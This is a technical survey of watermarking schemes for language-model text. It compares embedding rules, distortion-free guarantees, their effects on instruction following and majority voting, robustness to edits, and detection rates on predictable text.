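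*High-Rate Public-Key Pseudorandom Codes for Edit Errors* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds binary codes that tolerate insertions and deletions, using the same assumptions as Christ and Gunn. The method turns k edits into about k² wrong bits, so the tolerated share of edits approaches zero as the text grows. Embedding errors also count as edits, so the guarantee doesn't cover predictable text, where embedding alone gets a fixed share of the bits wrong.

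### Why nothing survives arbitrary changes to half the tokens

If an editor can choose which tokens to change, no scheme can reliably detect a watermark after changes to half of them when each token carries one bit of entropy. Withstanding random substitution of almost half the tokens is therefore close to the limit for chosen edits. Mazor and colleagues show this with a model that writes "Zero" or "One" with equal probability at each of 2L steps. By changing up to L tokens, an editor can turn its output into any of more than half of all possible sequences. A detector that still recognised the watermark after any such change would have to flag all of those sequences, so it would also flag more than half of the sequences produced by flipping a coin, without a model.

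The same counting gives limits for lighter editing. A detector that withstood any 16 changes to a 40-token text of this kind, or 40% of its tokens, would flag at least 13% of coin-flip sequences. For the same share of a 150-token text, which is 60 changes, the minimum is about 0.9%. In longer texts, a detector can therefore withstand changes to any share of the tokens below one half, but not to half of them.

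Forced tokens reduce the amount of editing the signal can survive. If only a quarter of the tokens offer an even choice and the rest are fixed, only that quarter can carry signal, so changing half of it, an eighth of the text, is enough to erase the signal. Random substitution does less damage because most of it falls on tokens that carried no signal.

### Message accuracy after back-translation

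Gilani and colleagues tested ArcMark by translating sentences into French and back. Each sentence had a 10%, 20% or 30% chance of being translated. The table shows how often the detector recovered a complete two-byte message.

| Model and length | Unedited | 10% of sentences | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, 50 tokens | 59.8% | 37.7% | 32.8% | 25.7% |
| Llama3-8B, 100 tokens | 90.3% | 70.4% | 60.9% | 50.7% |
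| Llama3-8B, 300 tokens | 97.6% | 95.5% | 93.3% | 90.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, 50 tokens | 46.6% | 30.7% | 26.1% | 22.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, 100 tokens | 80.5% | 59.7% | 53.2% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, 300 tokens | 93.7% | 88.6% | 86.4% | 83.4% |

In 300-token texts, translating 30% of the sentences lowered the share of messages recovered by 7 percentage points on Llama3-8B and 10 on Qwen3-8B. In 100-token texts, the drops were 40 and 36 points. BiMark recovered only 77.1% and 61.8% of messages from 300-token texts under the same editing.

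The drop in accuracy from no editing to 10% editing looks too large to come from translation alone. If a 50-token text has three sentences, 27% of such texts would contain a translated sentence. Even if all of these texts lost their message, accuracy on Llama3-8B would fall only to about 44%, but it fell to 37.7%. Splitting the text into sentences and rejoining them may have caused some of the loss, for instance by changing the spacing.

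The 300-token news texts in this test had about 40 times as much entropy as the 16-bit message. At 0.3 bits per token, the entropy of some reasoning answers, they would have had less than six times as much.

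## When a watermark can leave instruction following unchanged

A watermark can carry a readable signal without making single answers follow instructions less often. To do so, it needs a rule that, averaged over keys, gives every whole answer the same probability as the unmarked model does. Designers call such a rule distortion-free, but they also use the term for weaker and stronger guarantees, including one that no working watermark can meet.

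### What "distortion-free" can mean

*Unbiased Watermark for Large Language Models* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes a toy model that writes 0 or 1 with equal probability. The key is also a random bit, and the watermarked model writes the key. If the key is 1, the model always writes 1. Averaged over both keys, it still writes 1 half of the time.

If the toy model writes ten bits using the same key bit at every position, the output is either ten zeros or ten ones. Each bit is still 1 for half of the keys, but 1,022 of the 1,024 possible strings can no longer occur. If each position has its own key bit, all 1,024 strings are equally likely across keys. But a second answer under the same key always repeats the first, whereas two unmarked answers would match only once in 1,024 times.

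| What stays the same | Averaged over keys? | Names in the literature |
|---|---|---|
| The output distribution under every single key | No | Perfectly distortion-free per key |
| The probability of each next token | Yes | Step-wise distortion-free |
| The probability of each whole answer | Yes | Weakly distortion-free, one-shot-undetectable |
| The joint probability of several answers | Yes | Strongly distortion-free, n-shot-undetectable |
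| The result of any efficient test without the key, even on many answers | Yes, up to a negligible difference | Computationally undetectable |

The terms "step-wise", "weakly" and "strongly" come from *Distortion-free Watermarks are not Truly Distortion-free under Watermark Key Collisions* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024). A key collision occurs when the software uses the same pseudorandom values twice, as the toy model does when it reuses a key bit.

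### Why some keys must change the output

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) proved in *SIMPLEMARK* that a watermark has zero capacity if it leaves the output distribution unchanged for every key and message. Let Z be the value the embedder computes from the key and the message, X the token the model writes, and Q the model's original distribution. If X has distribution Q for every value of Z, then X is independent of Z, so the mutual information I(Z;X) is zero and a decoder can only guess the message. Kim and colleagues also showed that the capacity approaches zero as the permitted total variation distance does.

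The same reasoning applies to a zero-bit watermark. If the marked and unmarked distributions are identical under a key, the detector flags marked and unmarked answers equally often. More generally, the two rates can differ by at most the total variation distance between the distributions. A detector that flags 90% of marked answers and 1% of the same model's unmarked answers is therefore possible only if the distance is at least 0.89.

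A watermark that works well on whole answers drastically changes their distribution under the key in use, but averaging over keys hides this change. Kim and colleagues prefer a per-key standard because an attacker faces one real key. The change harms instruction following only if it moves probability from valid answers to invalid ones.

### Why average compliance on single answers stays the same

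Let f(y) be 1 if answer y follows the instruction and 0 if it doesn't. Let π(k) be the probability of key k, P_k(y) the probability of answer y under that key, and P(y) its probability without a watermark. The average compliance rate of the marked model is

Σ_k π(k) Σ_y P_k(y) f(y) = Σ_y f(y) Σ_k π(k) P_k(y) = Σ_y f(y) P(y)

The first step swaps the order of the sums. The second uses the guarantee for whole answers, that the average of P_k(y) over keys equals P(y). The result is the compliance rate of the unmarked model.

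This argument holds for any f, such as the number of constraints an answer meets or the mark a teacher would give it. Hu and colleagues call this property downstream invariance and point out that it requires the guarantee only for one answer at a time.

Preserving the probability of each token separately is not enough to leave instruction following unchanged. Suppose the toy model is told to write ten bits that include both a 0 and a 1. The unmarked model fails 0.2% of the time. If the same key bit sets all ten positions, the marked model always fails, although each bit still has the right probability when averaged over keys.

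### An example with one invalid token

At one step, a model assigns a probability of 45% to each of two valid tokens and 10% to an invalid one. The operator uses the green-list rule with a bonus of 2, and each token is green with probability one half, independently of the others. The table gives the chance that the model writes the invalid token.

| Invalid token | Green valid tokens | Share of keys | Chance of a violation |
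|---|---|---|---|
| Red | None | 1/8 | 10% |
| Red | One | 1/4 | 2.6% |
| Red | Both | 1/8 | 1.5% |
| Green | None | 1/8 | 45.1% |
| Green | One | 1/4 | 16.4% |
| Green | Both | 1/8 | 10% |

The average violation rate rises from 10% to 13.1% because the bonus can raise the rate by 35 percentage points but lower it by only 8.5. In an answer with ten such steps, chosen independently, the chance of breaking no rule falls from 35% to 25%.

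A distortion-free rule such as Gumbel-Max leaves the violation rate at 10%. It picks the invalid token for exactly 10% of keys.

The green-list rule tends to pull probabilities toward an even split, so it raises the violation rate where the model usually follows the instruction. But if a model had only two options and gave the invalid one a 90% probability, the same bonus would lower the violation rate to 83%.

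A grammar mask also prevents a watermark from causing invalid tokens. If the mask sets a token's probability to zero, multiplying it by the watermark's bonus of 7.4 still gives zero, so the token cannot appear. But a mask can enforce only rules that software can check while the model writes, so it can enforce JSON syntax but not a friendly tone.

### Repeated contexts

When the same few tokens (the context) recur in an answer, the steps after them receive the same pseudorandom values. Those steps are then no longer independent, so the guarantee for the whole answer fails.

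Hu and colleagues fix this by keeping a list of the contexts that have already occurred. When one recurs, the software draws the token with ordinary randomness. According to *SOLO* (Guo, Lin and colleagues, 2026), both SynthID-Text and vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, do this within each answer. The detector also ignores repeated contexts, so it doesn't count every "np" after "import numpy as" as new evidence. However, this leaves fewer tokens that can carry a signal in repetitive text.

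A list that restarts with each answer does not help when the same context occurs in many answers. Suppose an application asks thousands of yes-or-no questions, and every reply begins with "The answer is". A rule based on the previous three tokens gives "Yes" and "No" the same random numbers in every reply. If these are 0.9 for "Yes" and 0.3 for "No", Gumbel-Max selects "Yes" whenever the model gives it a probability above 8%. Another key might favour "No" just as strongly, so the average over keys matches the model's probabilities, but the provider is using only one key.

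Long answers to varied prompts use many contexts, so their average score under one key should be close to the average across keys. A benchmark of short replies in a fixed format may use far fewer contexts, so its score could depend on the choice of key.

### Repeated queries under one key

Wu, Cui and colleagues (2025) proved in *Analyzing and Evaluating Unbiased Language Model Watermark* that no detectable watermark can preserve the output distribution when users keep sending the same prompt under one key. A detectable watermark must change the distribution of answers under some keys. Under such a key, enough independent answers will reveal even a small change, just as enough flips will reveal a slightly biased coin.

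The researchers measured the watermark's effect on Romanian-to-English translations using BLEU, a score for how closely a translation matches a reference. They first took one translation for each of 1,000 prompts. They then took 1,000 translations for each of ten prompts and measured how far each prompt's average score moved up or down.

| Rule | BLEU, one answer per prompt | Average shift per prompt, 1,000 answers each |
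|---|---|---|
| No watermark | 20.17 | 0.12 |
| Green list, bonus of 2 | 17.94 | 2.00 |
| SynthID-Text | 20.41 | 2.53 |
| EXP-Edit | 20.49 | 2.41 |
| ITS-Edit | 17.99 | 5.07 |

SynthID-Text did not lower the overall score in the first test, as the expected-score argument predicts, but it shifted the scores of individual prompts more than the green-list rule did. This measure ignores the direction of the shift, so some of those scores may have risen. ITS-Edit lost more than two points, even though it is in theory distortion-free for single answers. It takes its random values from one fixed list, so the errors of a single key may not have averaged out across prompts.

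Variety also falls. Chen and colleagues proved that a distortion-free rule cannot increase the next token's entropy, measured under each key and averaged over keys. This is because the original distribution is a mixture of the keyed ones, and entropy is concave, so a mixture has at least the average entropy of its parts. Gumbel-Max reduces the entropy of a step under a given key to zero. SynthID-Text leaves a little. With the 30 tournament layers that Chen and colleagues used, two answers that reach an even two-way choice in the same context will continue with the same token at least 89% of the time, compared with 50% without a watermark.

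### Retries, voting and best-of-n

Loss of variety does no harm to a user who reads one answer, but it can do a lot of harm to an application that asks for several. Suppose the application checks each answer and tries again if it breaks the instruction. If 10% of answers fail independently, all three of three attempts fail only 0.1% of the time. If the watermark produces the same answer each time, all three fail 10% of the time.

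Best-of-n sampling, in which a program generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score, needs distinct candidates. *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models* (2025) calls the determinism of Gumbel-Max "fatal" for this purpose.

Guo and colleagues measured the loss for majority voting, where an application takes the most common of several answers. They used vLLM's default Gumbel-Max watermark and sampled ten answers per question from Qwen2.5-7B at a temperature of 1. The questions came from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

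| Task and format | All ten answers identical, unmarked | Marked | Majority answer correct, unmarked | Marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, short answer | 36% | 100% | 57.1% | 54.7% |
| TriviaQA, with reasoning | 2% | 88% | 63.5% | 59.4% |
| TriviaQA, JSON | 0% | 99% | 59.3% | 54.4% |
| GSM8K, plain | 0% | 8% | 92.8% | 90.7% |
| GSM8K, JSON | 0% | 23% | 92.8% | 88.3% |

Accuracy can fall even if single answers are no worse, because ten copies of one answer are worth only one vote, so voting can no longer correct occasional errors. Applications also use the share of votes as a measure of confidence. A correctly answered short trivia question had a larger majority than a wrongly answered one 83% of the time without a watermark, but only 50% of the time with it, which is no better than guessing.

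Format instructions make this worse because two answers may reason differently and then reach the same fixed words, such as "The answer is" or the name of a JSON field. If those words fill the context, both answers receive the same random numbers just before the decisive token. Guo and colleagues call these places template funnels. They proved that if the two answers' probabilities at that point differ by a total variation distance of 0.2, Gumbel-Max still picks the same token at least two-thirds of the time.

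Adding some true randomness may help only a little. vLLM also offers a two-key rule that uses the second key at 10% of steps, so two answers use the same key 82% of the time. If their contexts always coincide at the decisive token, ten votes carry as much information as 1.2 independent ones.

*Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models* instead adds a second random draw after the keyed one. This produces distinct candidates, but Guo and colleagues note that such methods give up the guarantee for single answers. When the only choices are one valid token and one invalid token with a probability of 10%, the invalid token's probability rises to about 18% if the second draw uses the softmax of the log-probabilities plus the keyed noise.

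### Keeping several answers independent

A provider can restore independence by using different pseudorandom values for each answer, but this makes detection harder. If each of the ten answers in a request has its own key, the detector has to test all ten keys. To keep the overall false-alarm rate at 1%, Guo and colleagues had to raise the z-score threshold from 2.33 to 3.09. Using a new key for every answer a service ever gives is impractical. Wu and colleagues showed in 2024 that the chance of an unmarked text matching at least one of M keys is 1 − (1 − p)^M, where p is the false-alarm rate for one key. With 100 keys tested at 1% each, that chance is 63%.

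*CertMark* (2026) adds a random number, called a nonce, to the inputs of the pseudorandom function. Answers with different nonces are independent. The decoder isn't given the nonce, so a nonce of r bits multiplies the number of candidates it must search by 2^r, as r extra bits of payload would. With a 10-bit nonce, ten answers all get different nonces about 96% of the time. At an entropy of 0.3 bits per token, the extra 10 bits require at least 33 more tokens.

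Another method takes random values from a long list, starting each answer at a random place. *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) shows that the distortion over many queries is at most the probability of reusing part of the list. With a list of 10,000 values, two 200-token answers overlap about 4% of the time. A longer list makes overlap less likely but takes longer to search during detection.

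The provider can also keep one key and share the list of used contexts among all the answers in a request. The first answer to reach a context uses the keyed values, and any later answer that reaches it draws its next token with ordinary randomness. The answers are then exactly independent. This doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem for repeated queries, which assumes the software generates each answer with no memory of the others.

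Sharing the list leaves fewer tokens to carry the watermark. In JSON answers to GSM8K problems, only 53% of the tokens that the detector scored carried it when contexts were four tokens long. SOLO, the method of Guo and colleagues, raised the share to 68% by making contexts more specific to each answer. Each of its contexts consists of the last two tokens and two earlier ones, which a hash function selects from the preceding 32 tokens.

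| Rule, one request for ten answers | Answers independent? | Marked answers detected at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One key | No | 51.6% |
| Ten keys, one per answer | Yes | 33.1% |
| One key, shared list of four-token contexts | Yes | 28.6% |
| SOLO | Yes | 37.1% |

SOLO's guarantee covers only the answers within one request. If a user sends the same prompt in a new request, the software starts a new list and reuses the key.

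Computational undetectability also holds across separate requests. Yossef and colleagues point out that no efficient benchmark can then show a loss of quality, because one that did could be used to detect the watermark. The same argument applies to a program that retries or takes a vote. An observer with unlimited computing power could still detect the watermark, so this guarantee is compatible with the impossibility theorem. Mazor and colleagues credit the first such scheme to Christ, Gunn and Zamir, who assumed only that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The scheme works on text with very little entropy, but the detector needs a large block of unedited text.

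### Temperature zero

At temperature zero, the model always outputs the most likely token, so a distortion-free watermarking rule leaves the text unchanged and carries no signal. Anthropic warns that six of its older models may not carry the watermark reliably when a developer changes the temperature, top-p or top-k setting.

A green-list rule can still mark text at a temperature of zero, because it changes which token is most likely. In the example with one invalid token, the unmarked model would never break the instruction at this temperature. With a bonus of 2, the model picks the invalid token whenever it is green and both valid tokens are red. This happens for one key in eight, so the violation rate rises from zero to 12.5%.

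### Whether any embedding degrades instruction following

Some watermarks, such as Gumbel-Max, do not lower the average compliance of single answers, provided that the software skips repeated contexts. They can still change compliance on a particular prompt under a particular key, and they can make retries and voting less effective.

The software can avoid even these effects if it can identify which tokens are valid. In the example, it could use ordinary randomness to decide whether to write the invalid token, which it would do 10% of the time, and use the key only to choose between the two valid ones. The violation rate would then be 10% under every key, and retries would work as usual. The key would still change the distribution of tokens, as Kim and colleagues' theorem requires, but only among valid ones. A grammar can identify the valid tokens in JSON, but few other instructions have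 a comparable test.

The claim is true if the operator demands more signal than the valid answers can carry. In the earlier example of ten equally likely valid answers and a 1% false-alarm rate, the model could bring the miss rate below 90% only by writing some invalid answers.

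## Choosing an embedding rule when most tokens are predictable

The choice of embedding rule for predictable text depends mainly on how many tokens the detector needs and how often the rule makes the model write something it would otherwise have avoided. Both depend on the next-token probabilities, so a fair comparison uses the same probabilities for every rule. For example, it could use a choice between two tokens with probabilities of 50/50 (1 bit of entropy), 90/10 (0.47 bits) or 99/1 (0.08 bits).

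Let a be the amount by which the watermark raises a token's average detection score, in standard deviations of a token's score in unmarked text. A marked text of n tokens has an expected z-score of a√n, which reaches 3 when n is 9/a². About one unmarked text in 740 reaches a z-score of 3 by chance.

### Why a fixed bonus fails

In the earlier example of "import numpy as np", giving every alternative to "np" a green-list bonus of 2 lowers the probability of "np" only from 0.99 to about 0.93. The colour of "np" is therefore weak evidence of whether the text has a watermark.

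For half of all keys, the two tokens in a 99/1 choice have the same colour, so the bonus changes nothing. Averaged over all keys, the bonus raises the green share from 50% to 51.7% and the unlikely token's frequency from 1% to 2.3%. A text made up of such choices would need about 7,800 tokens to reach a z-score of 3, and it would contain about 100 more unlikely tokens than unmarked text of the same length. With 90/10 choices, it would need 190 tokens, and the less likely token would appear 16.6% of the time instead of 10%.

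If two tokens have probabilities of 99% and 1%, an unlimited bonus would raise the share of green tokens to 75%, but the model would write the unlikely token a quarter of the time.

*SSG Logit Balanced Vocabulary Partitioning for LLM Watermarking* (2026) attributes part of the weakness to the random division of the vocabulary. If the software always gave the two likely tokens opposite colours, a bonus of 2 would raise the green share at 99/1 to 53.4%. That would double both the signal and the number of added errors. The detector would also have to estimate which tokens were likely in order to rebuild the lists.

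Suppose a watermark embeds a payload by dividing the vocabulary into four groups and giving a bonus to the group the message selects. "np" belongs to only one group, so most messages push the model toward unlikely tokens. *QuantileMark* describes this as a loss of message symmetry, because the quality of a user's text then depends on the number assigned to that user.

### How tournament sampling works

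SynthID-Text avoids these added errors by holding a tournament among tokens that the model itself proposes. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, describe the method, and Anthropic uses a version of it for Claude. With three layers, each step works as follows:

1. The software hashes the key with the four preceding tokens to get a random seed.
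2. From the seed, it gives every token in the vocabulary three random scores, one for each layer. Each score is 0 or 1.
3. It draws eight candidates from the model's distribution. The same token may appear more than once.
4. It pairs the candidates at random. In each pair, the candidate with the higher first-layer score wins, and chance settles ties.
5. The four winners form new pairs and compete on their second-layer scores.
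6. The last two compete on their third-layer scores, and the software writes the winner.

The detector recomputes every token's scores and averages them over all tokens and layers. The average is about one half for unmarked text and higher for marked text.

Most of Dathathri and colleagues' experiments use 30 layers, which would require drawing 2³⁰ candidates, or about a billion. The software can instead calculate how each layer changes the probabilities. If the tokens with a score of 1 have a total probability of G, a layer multiplies the probability of each of them by 2 − G and that of every other token by 1 − G.

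Suppose "overcast" has probability 0.6 and "grey" 0.4, and only "grey" scores 1 in the first layer. Then "grey" rises to 0.4 × 1.6 = 0.64 and "overcast" falls to 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. If only "overcast" scores 1, it rises to 0.84. If both have the same score, nothing changes. The average probability of "overcast" over all four score combinations is still 0.6, so the layer is distortion-free. The next layer starts from the new probabilities.

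Matches with more than two candidates give a stronger signal but distort the text. If "np" has a probability of 99% and another token has 1%, the other token wins a three-candidate match whenever it scores higher and is drawn at least once. Averaged over keys, a single layer raises that token's probability from 1% to 1.24% with three candidates but leaves it at 1% with two.

The standard version of SynthID-Text therefore uses two candidates per match. Dathathri and colleagues compared it with Gumbel-Max under the same hashing and treatment of repeated contexts. SynthID-Text gave better detection and kept more variety between answers. A live test on nearly 20 million Gemini responses found no loss of quality.

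Many providers speed up generation with speculative sampling, in which a small model proposes several tokens and the large model accepts or rejects them. Dathathri and colleagues give two ways to combine this with a watermark. One keeps the full signal but may slow generation, while the other keeps the speedup but may weaken the signal.

### Strong layers use up the entropy that later layers need

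Each tournament layer makes the next-token distribution more lopsided, which leaves less choice for the layers after it. When the choice starts between two equally likely tokens, 62.5% of the selected tokens score 1 in the first layer, 60.9% in the second and 59.7% in the third.

Chen and colleagues proved in 2026 that, for the distortion-free rules they studied, the expected green share, averaged over keys, never rises from one layer to the next. Their earlier argument about entropy applies because a layer's green share, like entropy, is a concave function of the probabilities the layer receives.

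Their remedy is to weaken every layer. If P is the distribution entering a layer and F the one that a full-strength layer would produce, the weaker layer produces

λF + (1 − λ)P

where λ is a strength between 0 and 1. This mixture is still distortion-free because F and P have the same average over keys.

In SynthID-Text, weakening a layer can help because it leaves more signal available to later layers. A layer's signal depends on the probability that two draws from its input differ. At strength λ, the layer gives λ times its full signal but lowers this probability for the next layer by only λ² times as much as it would at full strength. At a strength of 0.8, it therefore gives 80% of the signal with 64% of the reduction in probability.

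Chen and colleagues tested this on continuations of web text. The table shows the share of 150-token texts detected at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. MCMark is another distortion-free rule, used here with five layers.

| Rule | Llama-3.2-3B, full strength | Strength 0.8 | Mistral-7B, full strength | Strength 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SynthID-Text, 30 layers | 75.1% | 79.7% | 73.1% | 78.8% |
| MCMark, five layers | 77.2% | 78.5% | 78.5% | 82.2% |

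The gains were mostly smaller at 250 tokens, where every version detected more than 90% of texts. A strength of about 0.8 worked best.

Weakening the layers improves detection only when there are enough of them. At 250 tokens and a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, one layer of MCMark on Llama gave a detection rate of 86.6% at full strength and 77.1% at a strength of 0.8. With five layers, the rates were 91.8% and 93.7%. On Mistral, increasing the number of SynthID-Text layers from 25 to 30 lowered detection from 85.5% to 83.2% at full strength but raised it from 85.3% to 87.4% at 0.8.

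The tests covered web text, stories and long answers, but not code or maths, so the best strength for very predictable text may differ.

According to *Watermarkability* (Deng, Seif and Xie, 2026), OpenAI's textGrain also limits how much entropy the watermark uses. At a target false-alarm rate of 1%, textGrain detected about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and 95% of 400-token ones (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*). Detection was "substantially lower" for content with less freedom of wording, such as mathematics.

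### Watermarking as a matching problem

Another approach starts from the detector's score and works out the best way to match tokens to secret side information. *Optimized Couplings for Watermarking Large Language Models* does this for a single token. In the simplest version, the side information is one coin flip, and the software divides the vocabulary into "heads" and "tails" groups. The detector checks whether the token's group matches the flip.

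In a 90/10 choice, the likely token might be in the "heads" group and the unlikely token in the "tails" group. If the coin shows heads, the software always writes the likely token. If it shows tails, the software writes the unlikely token 20% of the time. The unlikely token still appears 10% of the time overall, but the written token's group now matches the coin 60% of the time, compared with 50% in unmarked text.

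If both tokens are in the same group, the match rate stays at 50% whatever the software does. A fixed division could put two tokens in the same group permanently, so the method divides the vocabulary at random. The two tokens are then in different groups half of the time, and the average match rate is 55%.

This method, called the correlated channel, still wastes choices when both tokens are in the same group, because the software writes the unlikely token 10% of the time without gaining any signal. SimplexWater, which Tsur and colleagues developed next, can save the unlikely token for cases where it adds signal. For almost any two tokens in a large vocabulary, this raises the gain at a 90/10 split from 5 to 10 percentage points, so the detector needs only a quarter as much text.

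### SimplexWater and error-correcting codes

SimplexWater uses a table with one row per token, containing a score of 0 or 1 for each value of the side information. If two likely tokens have identical rows, choosing between them carries no signal, so their rows should differ in as many places as possible. Error-correcting codes use the same property, since a few errors cannot turn one codeword into another if the two differ in many positions.

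SimplexWater takes its rows from the simplex code, in which every pair of codewords differs in the same number of places, slightly more than half. It numbers the tokens and the side-information values in binary. The score is 1 if the two numbers have a 1 in the same position an odd number of times. For four tokens, the table is:

| Token | Side information 1 | Side information 2 | Side information 3 |
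|---|---|---|---|
| A (00) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B (01) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C (10) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| D (11) | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose B has a probability of 90% and C 10%. C scores a point that B would miss only when the value is 2. The software therefore always writes B when the value is 1 or 3, and writes C 30% of the time when the value is 2. C still appears 10% of the time overall, but the average score rises from 0.67 to 0.77.

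For a real vocabulary, the software solves an optimal transport problem at each step, as ArcMark does. The solution gives the highest average score possible while keeping every token's probability unchanged when averaged over the side information.

Tsur and colleagues state that no table of 0s and 1s can guarantee a gain of more than

m(1 − λ) / (2(m − 1))

where m is the size of the vocabulary and λ, between 1/2 and 1, is the highest probability that any token may have. The limit holds at λ = 1/2, but it is too low for more predictable steps. Removing token A from the table leaves three tokens, and at λ = 0.9 the formula gives 0.075. Yet a 90/10 choice between any two of those tokens gains 0.1. Their theorem that SimplexWater is the best possible rule of this kind therefore doesn't hold for the most predictable steps.

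### HeavyWater and rare high scores

HeavyWater replaces the 0s and 1s with random numbers from a heavy-tailed distribution, which produces very high values more often than a bell curve does. Tsur and colleagues proved that this can help when one token is much more likely than the others.

The best matching selects the unlikely token where its score exceeds the likely token's by the most. If the unlikely token has a probability of 1%, only the top 1% of score differences contribute to the signal. A score distribution with a few very large values increases their contribution.

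Gumbel-Max is a special case in which the scores follow a Gumbel distribution and the side information can take infinitely many values. In this case, the gain in the average score for a two-way choice equals the step's Shannon entropy in nats. Tsur and colleagues tried several heavier-tailed distributions and chose the lognormal, which gave the best detection in practice.

A table of 0s and 1s shows the effect if the 1s are rare. The last two rows below use optimal matching with random tables in which one score in 10 is a 1 for the first row and one in 100 for the second. Each figure is the number of tokens needed for an expected z-score of 3.

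| Rule | 50/50 | 90/10 | 99/1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green list, bonus of 2 | 62 | 190 | 7,800 |
| Gumbel-Max | 36 | 140 | 3,900 |
| Tournament, one layer | 140 | 1,100 | 92,000 |
| Tournament, three layers | 61 | 410 | 31,000 |
| Correlated channel, two groups | 36 | 900 | 90,000 |
| SimplexWater, typical pair | 36 | 225 | 22,500 |
| One score in 10 is a 1 | 100 | 100 | 8,100 |
| One score in 100 is a 1 | 910 | 910 | 910 |

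All the rules except the green list are distortion-free. Making high scores rarer helps with 99/1 choices but hurts with 50/50 choices, so no single table is best for every text. The tournament figures would improve with more layers. Even the best rule for 99/1 choices needs 910 tokens, which is more than most chatbot answers contain.

### Measured gains at low entropy

Tsur and colleagues tested both methods on financial questions and code completion with three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. Their main measure was the p-value, the probability that unmarked text would score at least as high.

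HeavyWater was the most detectable of the distortion-free methods, which included Gumbel-Max and SynthID-Text with 15 layers. In a test on code with Llama2-7B, the new methods raised −log10(p) by up to 250% over the green-list rule with a bonus of 2, and distorted the text less. A 250% gain would turn a p-value of 1 in 100 into 1 in 10 million.

Both methods can also strengthen the signal by raising the probability of high-scoring tokens after the matching. This option, called tilting, improved detection noticeably with a small change in the text. But it again distorts the output by making the model write some tokens more often than it otherwise would, so an operator who cares about exact instructions should leave it off.

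The theory assumes that the side information is perfectly random and that the detector only averages scores. Earlier results by Li, Ruan and colleagues show that better tests exist for edited text.

### Watermarkability: the least distortion for a given signal

Some watermarks need the model to choose a favoured token almost every time, for instance to reveal later edits. Deng and colleagues measure how much such a rule must distort the model. Their watermarkability cost is the smallest KL divergence from the original distribution among distributions that give the favoured tokens a chosen total probability τ.

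If the favoured tokens already have a total probability M below τ, the cost of the step in bits is

τ log2(τ/M) + (1 − τ) log2((1 − τ)/(1 − M))

If M is at least τ, the cost is zero. Adding the same bonus to the logit of every favoured token achieves this minimum, because it leaves the relative probabilities within each group unchanged. The bonus needed is

ln(τ/(1 − τ)) − ln(M/(1 − M))

To reach a total probability of 99%, favoured tokens that start with half the probability need a bonus of 4.6, which makes the output distribution diverge from the original by 0.92 bits. If "np" has a probability of 0.99 and is not favoured, the bonus rises to 9.2 and the divergence to 6.5 bits, and the model would write something other than "np" 99% of the time.

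To measure the cost for a real model, Deng and colleagues generated one unmarked answer to each of 256 questions. They applied six rules to the same next-token distributions and averaged each rule's cost over the steps. The measurement needs no marked text, so an operator can use it to reject a rule early.

For rules that favour half of the vocabulary, the average penalty was 1.4 to 1.7 bits per token on OPT-125M, a small older model, and 3.4 to 3.5 bits on Qwen3-8B. For rules that favour a quarter, it was 2.8 bits on OPT and 6.6 bits on Qwen. Qwen's text is more predictable, with a perplexity of about 2.1 when unmarked, compared with 8.5 for OPT.

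Across the 12 combinations of model and rule, the cost had a correlation of 0.93 with the rise in perplexity under a bonus of 20. On Qwen, that bonus multiplied perplexity by 3.6 to 13.2.

### How much training helps

Deng and colleagues also trained an adapter, a small set of additional weights, to make the favoured tokens more probable while choosing ones that fit the context. The software then adds only the bonus still needed to reach 99%.

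| Average over six rules | OPT-125M | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus needed without the adapter | 4.78 | 5.09 |
| Bonus needed with the adapter | 3.64 | 4.11 |
| Reduction in perplexity compared with a bonus of 20 | 46.3% | 5.2% |

The gain on Qwen is small, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.6% to 9.3%. Perplexity rose for two of the six rules, and perplexity overall was still 2.6 to 14 times that of unmarked text.

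The larger gain on OPT is hard to interpret. For two rules, perplexity fell to between 3.2 and 4.4, at most about half that of unmarked text. Repetitive text can also have low perplexity, so the drop doesn't show that the answers were better.

Deng and colleagues did not remeasure the watermarkability cost after training. Training cannot lower the cost relative to the original model, because the cost is already the minimum over all distributions that reach the target. The adapter can only make the distortion less harmful by steering the model toward better tokens within the favoured set.

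Skipping predictable steps helped much more. A green-list rule that applied its bonus of 20 only at high-entropy steps gave Qwen a perplexity of 2.18, close to the 2.1 without the watermark.

### A decision procedure

An operator can choose a rule in four steps:

1. Sample unmarked answers with the real prompts and settings, and record the entropy of every step.
2. Check the whole answer. If it has less than 6.6 bits of min-entropy, no distortion-free watermark can catch every marked answer at a false-alarm rate of 1%. A payload needs its own bits in addition.
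3. Choose a rule from the table below according to the average entropy per token. The boundaries are approximate.
4. Test detection on answers of the length that users actually receive.

| Entropy per token | Typical output | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| About 1 bit or more | Stories, open-ended advice | SynthID-Text, with weaker layers if tests confirm the gain |
| About 0.1 to 1 bit | Step-by-step reasoning | HeavyWater or Gumbel-Max, without tilting |
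| Below about 0.1 bits | Fixed replies, exact copying | No watermark, unless the detector can find a few open steps |

At the upper end of this range, ArcMark is a distortion-free option for embedding a payload. If individual tokens are too predictable but a sentence has several good wordings, the provider can choose among whole sentences instead.

In the middle range, detection works better if the detector can tell which steps were open. Suppose a 300-token answer has 30 open steps, each an even two-way choice, and 270 forced tokens, for an average of 0.1 bits per token. With Gumbel-Max, the expected z-score is 0.9 if the detector scores all 300 tokens and 2.7 if it scores only the 30 open steps. Entropy thresholds for code exclude low-entropy tokens for this reason.

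### When to embed nothing

With a distortion-free rule, a provider largely doesn't need to choose which tokens to mark. Aaronson, in *Anthropic’s LLM watermarking*, points out that such a watermark acts only on tokens with "nontrivial entropy". A provider can leave it on for a sum or a quotation without adding errors on average. The detector should then report that the text contains too little signal, because a negative result would be almost no evidence about who wrote it.

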